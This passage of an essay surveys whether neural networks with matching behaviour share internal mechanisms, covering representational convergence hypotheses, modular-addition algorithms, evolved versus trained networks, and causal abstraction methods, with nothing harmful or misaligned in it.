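where each L is a constant that limits how much the mismatch can grow in going back one layer. These constants multiply. If each were 2, going back ten layers would multiply e² by 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the theorem would guarantee nothing unless the final mismatch were tiny. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the constants for standard architectures.

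There is some experimental support. In one study, image networks trained from different seeds were close to weak alignment before each nonlinear step, moved apart after it, and came together again at the next layer. Another study found that harder tasks made recurrent networks' activity more similar across seeds, even as the weights became more different.

The argument relies partly on architecture as well as behaviour, because the theorem assumes that the two networks have the same type of nonlinear function and layers that correspond. For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi extend the matching to the neurons and, with some qualifications, the attention heads. The matching does not cover individual channels of the residual stream, as one would expect, since rotating the stream's coordinates need not change the network's behaviour.

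### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Contravariance concerns networks that solve the same task. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims more broadly that capable networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Text and photographs depend on the same reality, so a network that models either of them well should have to capture the same structure. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects.

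Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* describes the main experiment. Huh gave captioned pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and the captions to 11 language models. The researchers could not compare activity number by number between the vision and language models, so they compared which items each model treated as similar.

The measure, mutual nearest neighbours, starts with a picture and its caption. It finds the ten other pictures whose representations in the vision model are closest to the picture's, and the ten other captions whose representations in the language model are closest to the caption's. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the overlap for that item is 0.3. The overlap is then averaged over all items. With 1,024 items, chance alone would give an average of about 10/1,023, or 0.01. The average is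 calculated for every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other, and the highest is the final score.

The scores rose steadily as the language models became more capable, so better performance went with closer internal resemblance to the vision models. This gives some support to matching by behaviour. But two models can have overlapping neighbours without sharing a mechanism. A vision model might place a harbour near a beach because both pictures are blue at the bottom, while a language model might place their captions together because both mention the sea.

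In an interview with Quanta Magazine, the computer vision researcher Alexei Efros objected that the Wikipedia pictures and captions are meant to contain much the same information, and that most of what we see is harder to put into words. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) partly supports this. In newer models, the trend persists when the captions are clean and informative, but agreement between vision and language models remains well below agreement between models of the same kind.

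### The correction

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers had measured it. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Maria Brbić's group at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, began by asking why two random, untrained networks should get a similarity score above zero.

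Wider models can look more alike on global similarity measures even if they have learned nothing in common. These measures compare the whole pattern of similarities or distances among the test items, and the best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA). When a layer has many channels and the test has few items, unrelated patterns can line up by accident, so CKA's chance score grows roughly with the number of channels divided by the number of items. Nearest-neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance score depends on the number of neighbours and items rather than the number of channels.

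Depth has a similar effect. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 scores tends to exceed the highest of 144, even if every score is due to chance.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best pair of layers. They did this many times and set a threshold, τ, that chance scores exceed only 5% of the time. They set any real score s below the threshold to zero and rescaled the rest as (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Suppose a large model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a small one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.28. Both get a corrected score of 0.17, so the large model's apparent advantage disappears.

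Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores did not rise systematically with model size. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation remained about 0.85. More capable language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models, but did not systematically match them better on the distances between items. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods rather than one global geometry. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since a shared global geometry would also produce shared neighbourhoods.

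Others have since questioned both halves of this conclusion. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested the agreement about neighbours on much larger sets of items and found that overlap among the ten nearest neighbours falls sharply as the set grows. It gives examples in which the vision model and the language model share a match in the smaller set but have different, closer matches in the larger one. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least part of this fall to the test becoming stricter, since ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 items but the closest 0.001% of a million.

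You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the earlier comparison had mixed up two differences. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They looked instead at the shortest network of links that joins all the items. Capable models increasingly shared these links, even after the EPFL correction, but the trend weakened when link lengths also had to agree. Shi and colleagues replied that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this global measure mostly repeats the local one.

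They also think the EPFL correction can remove a real trend. Its threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair where the models are most alike. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, the trend kept its direction. Local convergence is therefore better established than global convergence, which remains an open question.

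None of these measures tests how a model uses its representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) comes closer by finding, for each word, the direction of change in a model's internal activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation approximately aligns these directions between vision and language models. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision–language model's internal activity for one region of an image, the second model reported a different object there.

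This is better evidence than overlapping neighbours because an intervention changed the output as predicted. It shows that similar directions have similar effects in the two models, but not which components produce those directions. Two models could respond to the same signal while computing it differently.

### The Umwelt hypothesis

Bosch and colleagues accept that many networks have similar representations but offer a different explanation. They borrow the biological term "Umwelt", the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that humans cannot see, but does not see red. An artificial network also has an Umwelt, which depends on its architecture, training data and objective. On this view, two systems develop similar representations to the extent that these constraints overlap, and they need not be approaching a single best representation.

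The two hypotheses differ most clearly in what they imply about differences between systems. If all capable systems are approaching one optimum, their remaining differences should be errors or noise. Bosch and colleagues argue that many differences are systematic and useful. For example, a network trained to recognise dog breeds detects different features from one trained to find tumours, and neither is a worse model of the world.

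Bosch and colleagues also think researchers have compared too narrow a range of systems. Most vision models learn from photographs that humans took of their surroundings, and many learn to sort them into categories that humans named. Language models learn from human writing. Agreement among such models may show only that they have similar Umwelten. Bosch and colleagues propose testing this with more varied data, architectures and objectives, but report no such experiment.

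Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They partly recognise that the differences between bee and human vision do not refute a claim about systems with ample data and capacity. They also allow that some representations, such as one for solid obstacles, could be universal. Their argument is more effective against the claim that existing similarities prove a universal optimum.

The Platonic and Umwelt hypotheses both predict that two language models trained on similar text for the same purpose will have similar representations. Their predictions differ for systems with different histories and purposes, such as a language model and a network trained on echolocation. If Bosch and colleagues are right, a behavioural match is better evidence of similar internals when the systems also learned under similar constraints, so researchers who rely on behaviour still need to know something about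 architecture and training.

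## Whether the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms

Two models' behaviour doesn't logically prove that they share a mechanism, however closely it matches. Even if every model with mechanism M produces behaviour B, a model that produces B might do so through a different mechanism. Concluding that it must have M is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin found the same pattern in neuroscience when they put arguments about artificial networks and brains into formal logic. Researchers reason that if a network worked as the brain does, its outputs or activity would resemble the brain's. They then observe a resemblance and conclude that the network works as the brain does. The premise supports only the conclusion that a network without the resemblance does not work as the brain does.

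Philosophers of mind call a state or capacity multiply realisable if systems with different physical make-up can have it. Hilary Putnam used this idea in the 1960s against the theory that pain is a brain state. An octopus's nervous system is very different from a human's, but an octopus can presumably feel pain too.

Two machines can do the same calculation by different mechanisms. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cash register, using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal numerals and carry digits, or it might work in binary. At the implementation level, it might consist of gears or silicon circuits. Two registers that always print the same totals match at the computational level but may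 differ at the other two.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that imitates an intelligent speaker by looking up every reply in an enormous table. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use studies of models' internals to argue that language models are not like this machine. They point out that we can infer little about how a model meets its training objective from the objective itself.

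None of this makes behaviour worthless as evidence. Its value depends on how often systems without the mechanism behave in the same way, as Bayes' rule makes explicit:

odds of M after observing B = odds of M before × P(B given M) / P(B given not M).

Suppose half of all trained networks used one procedure, half used another, and both procedures always gave the right answer. Even a thousand right answers would not change the odds that two networks used the same procedure, because they would give those answers either way. So it matters whether networks do learn different procedures for the same task.

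### The clock and the pizza

The best-studied test case is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2 because the count starts again after 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) then described a different procedure in networks of almost the same design. Those networks added numbers from 0 to 58, and the count started again after 58.

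Both procedures begin by placing each number on a circle. Each hour on the dial spans 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The clock procedure adds these angles to get 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

The pizza procedure instead averages the two points, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them. For 9 and 5, the midpoint is at 210 degrees and 0.5 from the centre of the circle, which has a radius of 1. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which is 2 o'clock again.

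The doubling is needed because pairs with the same sum can have averages on opposite sides of the centre. The pair 11 and 3 also makes 2, but its average lies at 30 degrees, which doubles to 60 as well. All the pairs that make 2 have averages on the line through 30 and 210 degrees, and the areas closest to such lines look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the average of a and b is

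cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in brackets depends on the sum of the two numbers and gives the direction. The factor in front depends only on how far apart the numbers are, and its size gives the distance from the centre.

The procedures also need different operations. To add angles, a network has to multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other, which attention can do. To double an angle, it can use absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and absolute values are easy to build from ReLU neurons. With this approximation and a similar one for the sine, 9 and 5 give an angle of about 63 degrees instead of 60, which is still closest to the position of 2.

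The pizza procedure fails when two numbers lie opposite each other on the dial, because their average is the centre, which has no direction. 9 and 3 average to the centre, and so do 8 and 2, although the first pair sums to 12 and the second to 10. The network therefore needs more circles, with the numbers spaced differently on each. Each spacing is called a frequency. If each hour takes up 60 degrees, for example, 9 and 3 both land at 180 degrees, and the opposite point is 0 degrees, which is 12 on the ordinary dial.

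Zhong and colleagues found companion circles of this kind in a trained network, but these contributed little to its final predictions, which relied mainly on three other circles. With 59 numbers on each circle, no two are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is often not nearly opposite on another. For example, the midpoint between two numbers 29 apart is 0.08 from the centre on one of the three circles, but 0.44 and 0.39 on the other two. The network got 32.8% of the sums right when the researchers restricted it to a single circle, and 91.4% when it used all three.

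### Telling the two procedures apart

Both kinds of network can get every sum right, so a test that recorded only their answers could not tell them apart. But a network outputs whichever possible answer it scores highest, and the two kinds compute these scores differently. On a single circle, the clock procedure always gives the right answer the same score. The pizza procedure multiplies that score by the distance of the average from the centre, so 2 gets the full score for 7 + 7 but half that score for 9 + 5. For 9 + 3, every answer scores zero.

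Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the right answer's score depends on how far apart the inputs are. The measure was 0.17 for a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. They also measured how the answers' scores changed when they slightly shifted the position of each input. Averaging treats both inputs alike, so in a pizza network the two shifts should change the scores in the same way. The changes matched almost perfectly in the network with constant attention (99%) and poorly in the other (33%).

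The measure based on scores needs no access to the network's internals, so the two networks' behaviour is not identical in every respect. The example shows that networks can give the same answers through different mechanisms. It doesn't show that this can happen when their scores also agree in detail, so it is not a counterexample to Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, which assumes such agreement.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention between these extremes. Weak attention favoured the pizza procedure and strong attention the clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. The transition came at stronger attention in wider networks. Some networks may have used one procedure on some circles and the other on the rest. Only about 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong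 and colleagues left for later study.

### A common algorithm

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm. They based this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a sum into smaller ones. On a 12-hour dial, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify a number. Dividing 9 and 5 by 3 leaves 0 and 2, which add up to 2, and dividing them by 4 leaves 1 and 1, which also add up to 2. The only number on the dial that leaves 2 in both cases is 2, so 9 plus 5 is 2 on the dial.

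This exact method does not work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues think the networks use an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that lie close together at its frequency, and the right answer belongs to the group. One frequency leaves many candidates, but several together single out the answer.

They proved that a network needs few frequencies even when it handles many numbers. Let n be the number of possible answers and m the number of frequencies, chosen at random. The right answer's score exceeds every other score by more than a share δ of the maximum, with probability at least ρ, if

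m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, a margin of a tenth and a probability of 90%, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so five frequencies are enough. In experiments with many values of n, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n, as the theory predicts.

McCracken and colleagues also fitted simple waves to the neurons of networks with one to four layers, including both designs that Zhong and colleagues used. They could replace the neurons with the fitted waves without lowering the network's accuracy over a wide range of training settings.

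This is good evidence that networks with the same behaviour can share a strategy where researchers had seen only differences. The claim excludes some networks, such as one that had memorised the whole addition table. But we still can't infer from shared behaviour that networks share a mechanism, in the sense of the same parts and operations. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two computer programs that carry out the same search but store their progress in different ways. They accept that models can have the same overall algorithm "despite mechanistic variability".

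In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further and argued that the clock procedure does not occur naturally in practice. In their account, each neuron just after the attention step adds a wave that depends on a to a wave that depends on b. If the two waves are in step, the neuron depends on the inputs only through the sum of their points on the circle. That sum is twice their average, which is the point inside the disc that the pizza procedure uses.

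To test this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of four designs and recorded which pair of inputs, a and b, activated each neuron most. Waves that are in step reach their joint peak when a and b are equal. In both designs from 2023, the peaks clustered around equal inputs in almost the same pattern. They also found the disc in a supposed clock network downloaded from the original study's files.

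If this result holds up, the best-known example of two mechanisms behind one behaviour is much weaker than it seemed in 2023. But the networks in the original study got very different values on both measures, so a similar geometry in one layer does not make them the same throughout. Another of the four designs receives the two numbers side by side instead of combined, and its neurons represent the two positions on the circle separately. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family of representations because a simple projection turns it into the disc. They also acknowledge that their results cover only modular addition.

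### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the point's colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every input in the task, whereas nobody could examine a language model's behaviour so completely.

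One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and the software altered the networks that produced them to make the next generation. There was no set target, and one line of descent happened to lead to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into standard layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layers and new random weights, and used gradient descent, the usual training method, to train it to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look the same.

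The networks' internals look very different. Kumar and colleagues drew each neuron's activity as a separate picture. In the evolved network, the left–right symmetry of the skull appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' activity is a disorderly patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the final output.

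Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes the two sides of the face separately, although one calculation would have been enough for both. It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another.

They then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, some weights controlled recognisable features. One changed the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print, but they published the full set and report that the printed ones are typical.

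The disorder might only be apparent, because rotating a layer's activity can make orderly features look scrambled. Kumar and colleagues think this is unlikely. They still found disorder when they looked at the trained network's activity along different axes, chosen by a standard statistical method. They also altered many weights at once in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes, and still only the evolved skull changed in meaningful ways.

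*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a butterfly from Picbreeder. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) extends the comparison to further training, where a network can lose what it learned earlier. Two models that behave alike may therefore respond differently to fine-tuning.

The skull is a better counterexample than modular addition because the two networks' outputs match in detail across the whole picture. The networks also have the same architecture, so the case counts equally against inferring a shared mechanism from a shared design. It is less informative about language models. Selection by human visitors produced one skull and gradient descent produced the other, whereas developers train practically all language models by gradient descent. The comparison doesn't show how much two networks trained that way would differ. Kumar and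 colleagues also describe the domain as a toy.

### Similar rhythms in simulated crab circuits

Neuroscientists found a related kind of variation in a small circuit that controls part of a crab's stomach. The circuit's neurons fire in a repeating sequence called the pyloric rhythm. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of the circuit with different cell properties and connection strengths. Some versions with very different settings produced nearly indistinguishable rhythms.

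Later simulations also suggest that the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of model circuits selected for similar timing, all of which fire in the same order even though 7 of their 15 parameters vary over more than 94% of the allowed range.

Trott cites the 2004 study as evidence that biological networks vary in mechanism. Whether they do depends on how the networks are described. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* uses a modified version of an earlier model of this circuit, in which seven inhibitory connections join three cells. If two versions of such a model differ only in the strengths of those connections and the properties of the cells, they have the same parts in the same arrangement. They are more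 like two transformers that both have an induction circuit with different weights than like two networks that use the clock and pizza algorithms respectively.

The hidden differences can still matter when conditions change. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* notes that neural systems can withstand some parameter changes but are highly sensitive to others. Two circuits with the same rhythm might therefore respond differently to the same disturbance. Trott observes that neurophysiologists still generalise despite this variety. They compare cells by function, gene expression, timing and connections, and do not expect every property to match.

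### Harder tasks and broader tests

A defender of behavioural matching could reply that these tasks are too easy. Adding two numbers or drawing one picture leaves a network with plenty of spare capacity, and according to the contravariance argument, harder tasks should have fewer solutions. Trott mentions a similar expectation, based on the Platonic representation hypothesis, that larger and better language models may converge on more similar mechanisms.

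This is a fair reply to the skull example, but it doesn't automatically apply to language models. Predicting text is hard overall, but it includes many easy tasks, such as adding two small numbers or completing a common phrase. A large model has far more capacity than any one of these tasks needs. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as using several kinds of mechanism in parallel, from memorised fragments and shallow rules of thumb to compact circuits. Two models could give the same answer by relying on different mixtures of these mechanisms. The difficulty of predicting text would then constrain the model as a whole, but it wouldn't determine how the model does any particular part of the task.

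Another reply is that the behavioural tests were too narrow. This is true of the clock and pizza algorithms, which produce different scores. It is also true of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. The network can answer the training examples correctly both before and after this change, even though it produces the answers differently. A test that included new examples would reveal the difference.

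Broader tests can suggest internal differences even within one model. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. They conclude that the model used different procedures for the two questions, but a single procedure could also have failed on the second because the model represented the animals' numbers less clearly. Kumar and colleagues add that larger models may stop making such errors but still have the internal division.

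A broader test does not necessarily help with the skull either, because the networks already agree across the whole picture. A researcher could enter coordinates beyond its edges, where training did not make the networks agree. If their outputs still matched there, the researcher could tell them apart only by examining their internals or by altering their weights and comparing how the outputs change.

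An experiment on harder tasks could settle much of this. Researchers would train many networks with the same architecture and size, each from separate random weights, on tasks of increasing difficulty, such as arithmetic with more and more steps. One team would see only the outputs, including the probabilities and the responses to unusual inputs, and predict which pairs of networks share a mechanism. Another team, without knowing the predictions, would identify the parts responsible in each network. It would then ablate them or transplant their activity into the corresponding parts of the other network in the pair to see whether they do the same job.

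The experiment would need two controls. One network may have several valid explanations, so the first control is to analyse the same network twice and measure how much disagreement comes from the method. The second is to include pairs of networks built to work differently, for example by training one to imitate the full outputs of the other while penalising it for using the same internal steps. A behavioural test that classed these pairs as matches would be too weak to rely on.

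If the defence is right, false matches should become rarer as tasks become harder, even among networks with spare capacity. If closely matched networks failed the transplant test about as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, task difficulty would not guard against false matches as the defence requires.

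## How much of the internals must match

The second team in such an experiment would need a standard to decide whether two networks match. Circuits can do the same job with different numbers of heads, in different layers or through different intermediate steps, and the team would have to say which of these differences matter. Trott lists the ways two circuits can correspond. Other researchers have devised tests that directly compare the networks' internal activity or swap it between them.

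### Five axes of correspondence

Trott models the list on the way neurophysiologists compare types of cell, and calls its entries "axes of correspondence".

| Axis | What has to match | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The job a component does, wherever it is | Both models have heads that do X |
| Position | The layer, or the relative depth | The heads are about halfway through each network |
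| Development | The point in training at which the component forms | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relations | How the component interacts with others | The heads come in the layer after heads that do Y |
| Configuration | A region or geometric structure in the space of weights or activity | The heads occupy the same region of weight space |

According to Trott, induction heads match on four of these axes. Heads that meet the functional definition appear in models of various sizes, develop along similar trajectories and tend to have similar relative depths. They also relate to other heads in the same way, because an induction head works with a previous-token head. Trott does not claim a match on the remaining axis, configuration. Trott suggests that these heads recur so widely because their function involves the tokens themselves, not a category that humans devised, and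 directly helps predict the next token.

The match in relations is less secure than the other three. Trott considers it true by definition, which is correct if "induction head" means one half of the two-head circuit. But the test with repeated random tokens, which Olsson and colleagues used for large models, does not require a previous-token head, so the relation needs separate evidence in those models.

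Some of the axes resemble the anatomists' tests for homology. The test of relative position identifies a bone by its neighbours, so it is closer to Trott's axis of relations than to a layer number. Configuration is a little like the test of detailed structure, since both involve agreement in fine detail. None of the axes resembles the search for intermediate forms, although training checkpoints could serve that purpose by showing how a head changed its role.

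However, anatomists treat a match on their tests as evidence of descent from a common ancestor. Trott does not offer the five axes as tests of homology, and none of them concerns descent. Two models trained from separate random weights could match on all five without inheriting anything from a common trained ancestor.

### Whether function is enough

Trott largely accepts the objection that function alone is enough to identify a circuit, so that if heads in two models do the same job, it doesn't matter that one formed earlier or in a different layer. Function is the minimum standard and probably the only axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits implement the same function. The other axes add information. If two circuits do the same job but form at different times, researchers can ask whether another difference between the models, such as their size, explains the delay. A match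 on several axes also adds confidence, because it makes it less likely that the functional match is a fluke of one test.

This reply works well for position and development, but it may give up too much on relations. A mechanism consists of parts and their organisation, so a claim of shared mechanism is partly a claim about how the parts interact. For example, the one-layer transformers that Olsson and colleagues altered can match the two-head circuit in function but differ from it in relations. Anyone who calls the two mechanisms the same needs a reason for treating this difference as unimportant.

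### Comparing representations and joining networks

The axes do not specify how to measure a match. The simplest direct test is to compare representations, as in the work on contravariance and the Platonic representation hypothesis. A match shows that two networks hold similar information, but they may not use that information, and they may have computed it in different ways.

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's internal activity. Researchers run an input through the early layers of network A, convert the resulting activity with a small connecting layer, and feed it into the later layers of network B. They train only the connecting layer. If the hybrid performs about as well as the original networks, B's later layers can evidently use what A's early layers produce.

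The hybrid could succeed even if the early layers of A and B work differently. Suppose A and B add numbers by different methods, and both have computed the sum by layer 5. Joining them after layer 5 would work because B's remaining layers need only the sum. Joining them earlier might fail, so it helps to try several layers. The connecting layer also has to be simple, because a large one could learn to do the addition itself, and the hybrid would then succeed even if A's early layers had done nothing useful.

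### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction tests the more specific claim that a network follows a stated algorithm. The researcher looks for activity in the network that plays the role of each intermediate value in the algorithm. To check the match, the researcher changes a value in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and sees whether the two give the same output.

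*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a network receives four items, grouped into two pairs. The network has to determine whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain equal items or neither does. One possible algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results.

In the input A A B C, the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the correct output is "false". In a second input, D E F F, the first pair is unequal. If the researcher runs the algorithm on A A B C but replaces its result for the first pair with the result from D E F F, both pairs count as unequal and the output becomes "true". If a network follows the algorithm, its output should also change from "false" to "true" when the researcher copies the activity that represents whether the first pair is equal from the run on D E F F into the run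 on A A B C. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

A network may spread one value over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map, a reversible formula that rearranges a layer's activity so that the value occupies a few numbers of its own. They swap those numbers and reverse the map. In the usual method, distributed alignment search, the map is linear, much like a rotation, and training finds the one that makes the swaps succeed most often.

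If two networks pass this test for the same algorithm, they match at that algorithm's level of detail, at least on the inputs tested. How close a match this is depends on the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also consider a coarser algorithm that checks only the first pair as a separate step and does everything else at once. Any network that follows the two-check algorithm also follows the coarser one, but the reverse is not true, so two networks could both pass the coarser test while handling the second pair differently.

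### When the map does the work

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that, without some such limit, almost any network can match almost any algorithm for its task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer's activity still identifies the input exactly.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity can produce each possible output.
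- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain how an arbitrary match is possible. If a layer's activity identifies the input, a sufficiently flexible map can in effect look up what the algorithm would do with that input. It can then put the network into a state that produces the required output, so the network passes the test even though the map supplied the algorithm.

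This also happened in practice when Sutter and colleagues used a small three-layer network on the task with two pairs. With linear maps, the two-check algorithm fitted the third layer much less well than the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. With flexible non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so this apparent finding disappeared. The most flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random, untrained weights.

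They found the same problem in language models, using the task about John and Mary and an algorithm whose one intermediate step records the order in which the names appear. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that can do the task.

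One reply is to allow only linear maps. In Pythia-410M, the linear map came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task, as it should in a good test. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they don't always do so. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did, so they too may have learned part of the task.

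Another reply is to test the map on new material. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way of reading the model's state. Existing test sets do not always reveal this problem, since the maps did well on unseen sentences with familiar names. Another useful control is to fit a map to an untrained copy of the network. If it fits that copy equally well, the fit is no evidence of a mechanism that training produced.

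These replies reduce the problem, but they do not give a rule for how flexible a map may be. Sutter and colleagues think researchers have to decide case by case. A comparison of two models should at least use the same kind of map for both, since a difference in fit could otherwise come from the maps.

### Many explanations of one network

Even with strict limits on the map, a single network may have several valid explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this with networks small enough to list the possible explanations. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

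They began by looking for circuits, meaning parts of the network that get every answer right on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, or about 536 per circuit on average.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and searching the network for each. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both checks succeed. The other checks for "first input only" and for "second input only", and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. The algorithms imply different internal states for the network. For example, given the inputs 1 and 0, both checks succeed in the first algorithm but only one does in the second. Yet they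 found 159 mappings onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including mappings for both algorithms.

The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 circuits may be smaller ones with unnecessary parts added. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700.

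When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations for each network fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off. This fits the idea behind contravariance, that more demanding tasks leave fewer possibilities open, though here the possibilities are explanations of one network rather than different networks. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear at that scale should show why.

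This complicates comparisons between models. Suppose one team finds the first XOR algorithm in network A and another finds the second in network B. The networks may still be exactly alike, because each might support both explanations. Unless researchers have tried each explanation on both networks, the different explanations are not evidence that the networks differ.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatist could accept multiple explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Those who want a single explanation could adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring an account of the parts that an explanation leaves out, or could require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

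The pragmatic reply is reasonable for someone who wants to control one network. It is less helpful for deciding whether a second network has the same mechanism, because two explanations that work equally well for the first may lead to different predictions about the second.

### Comparing algorithms without describing them

Sun and Toneva (2026) respond to this difficulty in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* by comparing whole families of networks. In their terms, an "interpretation" is a simplified, human-readable algorithm that describes how a network does a task, and an "implementation" is any network that the algorithm describes accurately enough. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

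This definition lets researchers compare two models without knowing either algorithm. If a researcher alters only the parts of a model that do not affect a given task, the altered model should have the same interpretation as the original, whatever that is. Making many such changes to each model produces a sample of its interpretation's implementations. The researcher then tests whether the two models' samples can be told apart.

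To measure how far apart two models are, Sun and Toneva combine the activity of each model's layers into one long list of values, H₁ for the first model and H₂ for the second. They find the linear formula that best predicts H₂ from H₁ without stretching the values, then do the same to predict H₁ from H₂. The distance d is the larger of the two errors.

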